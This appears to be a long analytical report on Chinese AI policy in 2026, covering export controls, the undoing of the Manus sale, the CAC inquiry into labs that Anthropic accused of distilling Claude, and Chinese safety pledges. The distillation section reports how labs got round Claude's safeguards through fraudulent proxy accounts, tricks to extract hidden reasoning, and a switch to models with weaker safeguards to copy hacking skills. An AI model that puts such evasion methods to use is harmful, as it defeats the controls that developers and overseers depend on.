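Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more serious allegation in July, claiming that Moonshot had developed its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls. According to the ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), neither company had publicly responded. Kratsios was speaking for one side in a trade dispute, so his claim needs further evidence. If it is true, one of China's best models was developed on hardware that Beijing was trying to make its industry less dependent on.

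### The undoing of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that became famous in the spring of 2025. The company developed its technology in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, reports that several ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks later. A research institute at Fudan University called what Manus did "bathing", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

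The state planner prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 under its security review of foreign investment. The companies took about four months to comply, and in August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again. Reuters described the order as one to "unwind" the acquisition, which takes longer than dropping a planned one.

The evidence for the outcome is Manus's own statement, which establishes who owns the company but not what Meta learned. If Meta's engineers saw the agent's code between December and August, they still had that knowledge after the sale was cancelled.

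Officials wrote general rules after the case exposed a gap, as they had after Didi's listing. In early June they tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Rong describes these rules, in force from 1 July, as a way to hold on to AI companies' people and shares, while the October proposal identifies the technologies that matter. Reuters' sources also said investigators were checking whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law.

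Limits on individual employees, such as the reported surrender of passports at DeepSeek, are harder to confirm. Engineers may cancel trips without being told to, and an outsider can't tell from their absence at a conference whether they were ordered to stay home.

### The meetings of June and July 2026

The Ministry of Commerce led meetings over about a month in mid-2026 on foreign access to Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Reuters revealed the meetings on 8 July in a story that AsiaOne carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

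All three of Reuters' anonymous sources described the meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two said the possible limits covered both closed models and more open ones. Two said the scope was unsettled and might include only future models. Only one source said officials had talked about making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Officials from the ministry and the state planner attended the meetings. Neither body answered Reuters' questions, nor did the three companies.

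Events in the United States help explain the timing. In June the US government had ordered the American lab Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that the US government might use Mythos, which is built for cybersecurity work, against China.

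In May, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable on open-source AI proposed three levels of control, according to a summary published in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would require a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be banned from public release or restricted to domestic use.

The meetings did not stop labs from publishing their models. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that on 27 July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could download and run it. The release did not defy the officials, who had reportedly only discussed limits, and Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies present. Still, the July story was not a sign that open releases were about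 to end.

### How the talks became a draft rule

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the process, said that some of the AI entries had changed since a first draft a few months earlier and that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the two ministries had listened to the main companies beforehand.

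None of them mentioned the meetings Reuters described, but the ministry, subject, months and kind of company all match, so these were probably part of the same consultation. Reuters' central claim is therefore well supported for an anonymously sourced report about Chinese officials, though the claims that came from only one source have no such support.

The draft is milder than most of the ideas that preceded it.

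| Idea discussed between May and July | Draft of October |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the best models | Online access stays free; transferring a restricted model requires a licence |
| Cover open models as well as closed ones | Past open releases exempt; new ones get automatic licences |
| Bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release | Export bans depend on training data and use, such as defence |
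| Make leaks a national security offence; restrict who funds start-ups | Not covered by an export catalogue |

Companies may have talked officials out of stricter limits, as the lawyers' account suggests. But Yuyuan Tantian chose those lawyers and has an interest in presenting the government as responsive to companies. The state also gains when foreigners build on Chinese models. The ministry's statement promises support for open-source AI and for cooperation with developing countries, so officials may have wanted a light rule for open releases whatever the companies said.

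Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), defended the catalogue as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. This argument fits the Manus case better than a model that anyone can download.

### Online services and transferred weights

The draft depends on a distinction between using a model and possessing it. When a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can record the exchange, change the model or cut the customer off. A customer who has the weights can run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back.

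Officials therefore ask whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the ministry, online services that run on a restricted model do not count as technology exports, and neither do small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count, though a Chinese company that uses its own cloud there may qualify for an automatic licence. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were using DeepSeek long before this and can continue to do so.

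The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, which the ministry says will let companies export almost as soon as they apply. This is counterintuitive, because publishing weights gives the whole world the model and so gives up more control than any other kind of export. A company that instead licensed the same model privately to one foreign bank, to run on the bank's own servers, would have to apply for a licence that isn't automatic.

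This makes more sense if Beijing's main concern is who owns and profits from the technology than if it is preventing misuse. The draft does, however, ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. An automatic licence would presumably not cover anything on the banned list.

The catalogue restricts a large model if it meets any one of three numerical tests: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), or capability among the world's top ten. ByteDance's August shipment gives a sense of the first. An H200 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would take

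10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the threshold. A lab that wants to cross it faster needs chips from elsewhere.

By Rong's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Moonshot and DeepSeek have already released their models' weights, Alibaba has released an open version of its model, and Caixin confirms that past open releases fall outside the controls. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, is therefore the only one of the four that would need an ordinary licence, and only if Baidu wanted to transfer it to someone abroad.

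The draft also bans exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information that bears on national security, and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Outsiders can count a published model's parameters but usually cannot see its training data.

Companies may find some of the limits hard to apply. For example, an agent falls under the controls if it can break a task into at least twenty steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. Those percentages depend on the tasks the tester picks. A model can also leave the top ten because a rival releases a better one. The Dacheng lawyers said companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply.

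### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

Most of the October text is only a proposal, but one part took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register on the commerce ministry's online system before it exports any listed technology. The ministry cites two articles of the Foreign Trade Law as its authority. By contrast, the draft lending rules that regulators released just before they stopped Ant's share sale in 2020 were not binding.

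Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists the exports that companies must register: sales of a technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad, and changes that put it under foreign ownership or control, as happened at Manus. Companies must also register exports begun but not completed by 16 October. They judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, but the ministry can require registration in other cases it specifies.

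Six days later Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai-based developer, had registered. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version of the report in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), another Reuters story, describes the registration as state approval in its headline.

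The Chinese wording is weaker. It says that the two companies had gone through the registration procedure and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The ministry's instructions likewise require companies to register but do not mention approval. Officials may have examined the applications closely or simply noted them. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

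Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese business newspaper, reported that MiniMax's registration covered some recently released models and some still to come, for both open release and licensing abroad. If so, the ministry now learns of at least some models before the public does. Even if officials never refuse anyone, they could use the register to see whom to call if they later wanted to tighten the rules.

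The companies also benefited. An analyst told Cailian Press that foreign customers had been wary of the legal risk in using Chinese models, and that a working registration procedure would reassure them. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses said that small companies had previously had to guess where the limits were and had limited their business abroad to be safe. No official had ordered this caution, and it would not have appeared in any record of penalties.

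### Why some demands worked faster

The four demands differ in how firm they were, how much they cost the companies and what law stood behind them.

| Demand | Form | Cost to companies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not import H200s without permission | Private instruction, then licences case by case | High | Applied and waited; used Nvidia chips abroad |
| Limit foreign access to the best models | Private talks, no reported order | Potentially very high | No visible limits; Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights |
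| Register exports of listed technology | Published notice under the Foreign Trade Law | Low | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days |
| Undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Published prohibition | Very high | Ended after about four months |

The cost of complying seems to best explain the difference in speed. Filling in a form took days and helped with customers, whereas cancelling a sale worth at least $2 billion took months, even though the order against the sale was firmer and had a legal basis.

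Legal backing is a weaker guide to whether a demand succeeds. The two demands with a published basis both succeeded, but companies also followed the import block, which had no published rule. Officials could enforce that block themselves by stopping chips at the border. They have no such checkpoint for overseas data centres that rent out computing power, and companies had more freedom there. The CAC had similar leverage over Didi because it could take the company's apps out of the app stores.

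Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the talks about foreign access barely count as a test because officials had not yet asked for anything definite. Some of the effect may also be hidden, since Alibaba or ByteDance might have delayed an open release out of caution after the meetings without outsiders knowing.

Moonshot's next model shows how hard it is to tell why a company holds back. On 24 October, eight days after the draft appeared, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training data. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want its open releases to strengthen the most advanced hacking abilities.

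The publication of the draft cannot have prompted Moonshot's decision about its training data, because a lab chooses that data well before it introduces a model, although the draft's restrictions on AI hacking tools make the decision look like obedience. Moonshot may have heard earlier what officials were planning, reacted to the alarm in Washington over Kimi K3, or acted on its own judgement.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, almost three weeks after the registration duty took effect. Anyone can download the model and test how well it hacks, but the download does not show whether Moonshot registered the model before releasing it.

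## The summons of seven AI labs in September 2026

In September 2026, after the talks on overseas access and a month before the draft export catalogue, the CAC reportedly summoned seven Chinese AI developers within twelve days. A report by Anthropic, an American competitor, had prompted the summonses. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, Anthropic accused all seven of secretly using its Claude models to train their own, and three of them of feeding their users' conversations into Claude.

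### How the labs used Claude

In distillation, developers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to their questions and train a weaker "student" model to imitate them. This takes less time and computing power than building the same ability from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used data from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama (Lin, 2026).

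Anthropic objects to labs doing this covertly and without permission. It does not offer Claude in China, so the labs went through proxy services, which opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen access keys. The labs mostly wanted the reasoning that Claude works through before it answers. Claude returns only a coded reference to the full text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, started a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Alibaba got Claude to write its reasoning into the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request.

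| Lab | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges | Its own customers' data sent to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Extracted Claude's reasoning to train Qwen | None reported |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded customers' requests and showed them Claude's answers | Yes, some of it military and from state firms |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | The same, for selected users of coding tools | Yes, some of it from police work |
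| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training | None reported |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude | Yes, from hundreds of users |
| SenseTime | No total | | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude | None reported |
| MiniMax | No total | | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company | Only from customers who had chosen an American model |

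The counts add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, the total Stan (2026) gives in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The counts cover different periods, so the labs' totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges averaged about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate but only about half of Alibaba's.

The totals also depend on which accounts Anthropic traces to which lab. Earlier in the year, it had told US senators that Alibaba was behind 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. Even if Alibaba had stayed at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day throughout July, the new total would leave about 58 million for May and June. Anthropic seems to have linked many more accounts to Alibaba since the earlier count.

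Stan describes all seven labs as relaying customer requests through Claude, but Anthropic accuses only Moonshot and DeepSeek of answering live customers this way. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to Claude Opus, while its customers thought they were using Kimi. That is just over 1% of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot over three months, though the ten days are only a sample.

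Beijing cared more about the content of the requests than about their number. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers who were building a case management system for a city police force, and from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency.

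### Seven companies summoned, two investigated

The news of the inquiry came from The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relied on people with knowledge of the matter. Jing Yang, one of its two reporters, wrote on X that the CAC had summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot "due to the examples the report detailed". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency that relayed the story in Chinese, added that officials had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was. Officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the United States.

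The CAC had published nothing, so these accounts are not independent of one another. The claim that a summons took place comes only from The Information's sources, and the number seven comes only from Yang's post. The press described only questions, so it is also unclear what officials demanded.

Yang's explanation for the choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot fits Anthropic's evidence. Alibaba ran the largest operation, but by Anthropic's account it sent Claude its own prompts and collected the reasoning that came back, which mainly harmed Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent out secrets belonging to others, including the state.

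Xiaomi's case helps test this explanation. Xiaomi also sent users' names, contact details and company data to Claude, but it was not a focus of the inquiry. Many of its users had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and Anthropic gave no example involving the Chinese military or police. The CAC therefore seems to have cared more about whose data was sent than about personal data in general.

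Alibaba's size and influence might also have protected it, although SAMR fined the company 18 billion yuan in 2021, when it was at least as powerful. Size also cannot explain why officials paid less attention to SenseTime and MiniMax.

### The rules on users' data

Chinese law already covered the conduct Anthropic described. The Interim Measures on generative AI bar providers from unlawfully passing users' inputs and usage records to others. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that sends personal data abroad must tell the people concerned who will receive it and get their separate consent. A company must also pass a CAC security assessment before exporting "important data", the legal category for information that could affect national security. Footage of military sites would very probably fall into that category.

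Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers, and thought DeepSeek probably had not told its own. If neither company asked its users for consent, both very likely broke the law. Customers who believed a Chinese model was answering could hardly have consented to a transfer abroad.

The labs' own terms offered little protection. In early 2025 DeepSeek's privacy policy acknowledged that it stored data on servers in China, Fortune (2025) reported. This worried foreign governments because it put their citizens' data within Beijing's reach. A company that stores data in China can still send a copy elsewhere, so the policy gave Chinese users less assurance than they might have thought. Anthropic considers the practices of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi probably inconsistent with their terms of service.

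The relaying may also have broken the licensing rules. If Moonshot let Claude answer some requests, its customers received replies from a foreign model that the CAC had never approved. Press accounts of the inquiry do not mention this possible violation, but it would give the CAC a second reason to be angry with Moonshot and DeepSeek but not with Alibaba.

### Did the state act only on data?

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. In July, White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry denied the claim and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according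 to a translation of its statement by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*). Xi Jinping was due in Washington within weeks. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance.

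Anthropic published its findings the next day. Within two weeks, the CAC was questioning the companies that two ministries had just defended. The ministries' and the CAC's positions were consistent because they concerned different conduct. Beijing did not object to labs learning from American models, even through fake accounts, but it objected to Chinese military data ending up on an American company's servers.

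The comparison with February and July is good evidence for this reading, but not conclusive. Anthropic's September figures were also much larger, and its claim that Kimi's answers sometimes came from Claude embarrassed an industry that Beijing presents as self-reliant. Either could have contributed to the CAC's reaction. The focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot counts against the larger figures as the cause, but it fits embarrassment as well as data security.

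Model safety does not seem to have been a reason for the summons. Anthropic claimed that Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable before releasing its own GLM-5.3. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu's staff reportedly turned to another American lab's model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic also warned that a distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have had good reason to prioritize Zhipu, but press accounts mention it only as one of the seven labs. Officials may have asked it questions that nobody leaked.

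The CAC acts against AI labs over harmful content as well as data security. The campaign it launched in April 2026 covered both. On 6 July it announced the results of the first phase, which involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (the Chinese name of MiniMax), according to Digital Policy Alert. So the CAC was already dealing with most of the big labs before Anthropic published anything. The September case shows only that when one document accused the labs of defrauding a foreign company, copying hacking skills and leaking Chinese data, the reported investigation was about the leak.

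### Anthropic's evidence and its interests

The list of companies suggests that Anthropic's document triggered the summons, rather than the US government's advisory two days earlier. According to Yang, the CAC summoned the seven companies on Anthropic's list. That list includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory did not name, and omits StepFun, which the advisory named.

Anthropic had evidence that Chinese officials probably lacked. A pre-launch test of Kimi cannot show which model will answer a customer six months later. As Lin notes, outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but only records of how a service handles requests can show where an online answer came from. Anthropic had such records because the requests had reached its own servers. The CAC could then check Anthropic's claims against the labs' logs and question the engineers, so it did not have to trust the company.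 Such foreign evidence could also help verify an international agreement.

Anthropic's staff had evidently examined some of the material, since they could describe what the Chengdu cameras showed and what the user wanted to know. The company also said it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. For Chinese officials, this made the leak worse than if the data had sat unread on a foreign server.

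But Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it sells Claude in competition with these labs. Lin describes it as both the accuser and the supplier. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, but argued that unauthorised distillation lets rivals develop models faster and undercut its prices. Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had championed the investigation behind the US advisory. The claim about customer data also helps Anthropic commercially by giving companies a reason to avoid Chinese models.

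Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. It published counts, dates and descriptions of methods, but not the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check its attributions. Researchers had complained in July that the US claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The September document was far more specific, and the CAC's reaction lends it some support, since Beijing had strong political reasons to dismiss it. However, a regulator may investigate a claim because it does not yet know whether it is true.

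Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment sent outside office hours. Neither accused company had commented publicly on the CAC's inquiry by 22 September, when Stan reported that it was still open and that officials had not decided on a penalty. The CAC had moved faster against Didi, ordering its main app removed from app stores within days of the company's stock market listing.

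Both labs continued to do business despite the inquiry. In October DeepSeek completed the commerce ministry's new export registration, and Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither event shows whether the labs stopped sending customers' requests to Claude. If they did stop, the CAC's questions may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had already banned the accounts it found and tightened its defences against the proxies.

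## What Chinese labs have promised on frontier safety and what they have published

No binding Chinese rule requires labs to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC's reported inquiry of September 2026 was about leaked data. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what the labs promise and choose to publish about these capabilities.

Chinese labs have signed an international pledge, launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a domestic one, organised by a state research institute that December. The Seoul signers promised to publish a specific document by a set date. Most of the domestic promises concern internal work that outsiders cannot see.

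### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, which did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest.

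The UK government added signers to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris. The new signers were Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025), which brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text of the commitments. The signers promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. Each company would set thresholds, the levels of risk it would find intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them, how it would check whether a model was approaching them, and what it would do then. If nothing brought the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. Companies could withhold details if publishing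 them would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they were still supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

Anyone can check whether such a framework exists, but judging its quality is harder. The post's author worried that a company could publish a "basically meaningless" framework unnoticed, because few readers checked whether labs followed their existing safety plans.

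*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an autumn 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, found that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. MiniMax and 01.AI could fairly argue that they had signed only days before the deadline, but Zhipu had almost nine months. By that autumn, all three were more than half a year late. No report of a safety framework from any of them has surfaced since.

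The labs had an example to copy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models, and some of the tests used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shanghai AI Lab had signed neither pledge, but it came closer than Zhipu did to producing what Zhipu had promised.

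### The domestic pledge of December 2024

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and SenseTime. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi were not among the first signers, so outsiders can compare those that signed with a few large developers that were not on the initial list. The 2021 pledges allowed no such comparison because SAMR collected them from nearly every big platform.

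The companies made six promises:

1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, and manage risk throughout a model's life.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software that run the models.
5. Disclose what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry.
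6. Research the safety of new uses, such as agents and robots.

Singer found the wording similar to Seoul's, and in places identical. Singer argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in November 2023.

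The main difference is that the Chinese pledge has no thresholds. Companies promised to define "realistic" baselines for risk, but they did not promise to withhold a model that exceeded them. Singer suggests officials may have found red lines too restrictive when they wanted to show they supported AI and had moved on from the crackdown on technology companies. The testing promise names industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as priority fields. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, and the closest the text comes to loss of control is a mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

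Officials were closely involved in this voluntary 2024 pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, announced it, and Singer expects companies to give it more weight for that reason. But no summons preceded it, and its text sets no deadline or penalty.

In 2024, the signers promised to test their models but did not promise to publish the results. They also promised to warn the public of potential risks, but a warning in a service agreement is enough to meet that promise. A company could therefore keep both promises by testing in private and adding a paragraph about risks to its terms of use, which would tell the public very little.

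### The update of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and institutes that started in February 2025. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) say the network presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers found that it had no staff or budget of its own.

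The new text adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and changes the sixth. Under the revised sixth promise, companies would assess how people could misuse AI in high-risk situations and try to prevent it. The phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents is gone. The update therefore puts more emphasis on misuse and, on paper, less on loss of control, even though the network's founding document had called for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

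| Pledge | Chinese signers | Promise closest to dangerous capabilities | What companies must make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu; MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025 | Set thresholds for severe risk and hold back models that exceed them | A safety framework by February 2025 |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Test before release; study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Abilities, limits and potential risks of models |
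| Commitments Framework, July 2025 | No companies named | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk situations | Same as in 2024 |

The text of this second round lists no companies, so it doesn't show which labs joined or refused. AI Frontiers nevertheless called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" and treated its absence as a warning sign. That same month, DeepSeek and other companies reportedly described on a CAICT website how they had carried out the December pledge. These are the companies' own accounts and are useful to outsiders only where they include details that can be checked.

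CAICT promised to follow up with the signers through disclosure, testing and verification. It already tests and certifies AI products, so it has the means to do this. But it also organised the pledge and belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry, which gives it some reason to report success.

### 857 releases and 31 safety results

The most systematic count of Chinese labs' published safety results comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun), looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the count.

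SemiAnalysis found a safety result it could tie to the model for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result available by the time the model came out. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the other 13, the companies had presumably published something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

The percentages probably make the labs look worse than they are. The total comes to about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of new flagship models any of them has trained. Labs usually publish a model in several sizes, with separate versions for chat, coding or images. If each version counts as a release, a lab that releases ten versions of a model and publishes a full safety report only on the largest has a disclosure rate of 10%, even though it has reported on the version that matters most.

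Counting variants more fairly would raise the percentage, but the nine companies would still have only nine results available at launch, an average of one per company in almost six years.

The count also cannot show whether the December 2024 pledge made a difference, because it goes back to 2021 and combines all nine companies in one total. Seven of them signed, while Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signers. Separate rates for each company, before and after December 2024, would show whether the signers had started to disclose more than they used to, and more than the other two. A signer that published no results would still not have breached the pledge, because the signers did not promise to publish them.

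Some of the 31 results may not concern severe risks. An earlier CAICT report, described in *AI Safety in China #24*, found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intent. A safety result can be a score for refusing illegal content, which does not measure whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The number of published dangerous-capability evaluations is therefore probably lower than 31.

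### Testing in private

China Economic Review notes that the labs could have run tests without publishing them. They certainly do this with public chatbots, which developers must test before registering them, and the public normally never sees the results. So a lack of published results is poor evidence that a lab does no safety testing.

A lab's silence about dangerous capabilities is harder to interpret, because no rule requires labs to test for them. A lab that did test would have reasons not to publish the results. A high score on a hacking test might draw attention from Chinese regulators and American officials, and the lab would gain little from announcing a low one.

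Open weights let people outside the labs do some of this testing. CAICT published full results of its security assessments of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark with a frontier safety section covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

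Concordia AI runs an independent risk monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Outside tests can establish how dangerous a published model is, but not whether its developer knew this before release. They therefore cannot show whether the developer kept the December pledge to test models before releasing them. They also do not cover models that a lab keeps for its own use.

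### Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's missing data

In 2026 two labs held something back, though no published Chinese rule required them to. On 14 August Zhipu said it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Zhipu published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate it during the delay.

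These steps resemble part of what Zhipu had promised in Seoul. Zhipu measured a dangerous ability, decided that the result was too high for a normal release, and told the public. But it did not publish a threshold in advance, so nobody can predict from this episode what it will do with its next model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had also tried to copy an American model's hacking skills before the release. If so, it was limiting a danger it had worked to create.

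Two weeks is also a short delay for a model that nobody can recall after release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking. Zhipu's partners may have used the delay to fix vulnerabilities or improve the safeguards, but once the weights are public, anyone with the skill to retrain the model can try to remove those safeguards.

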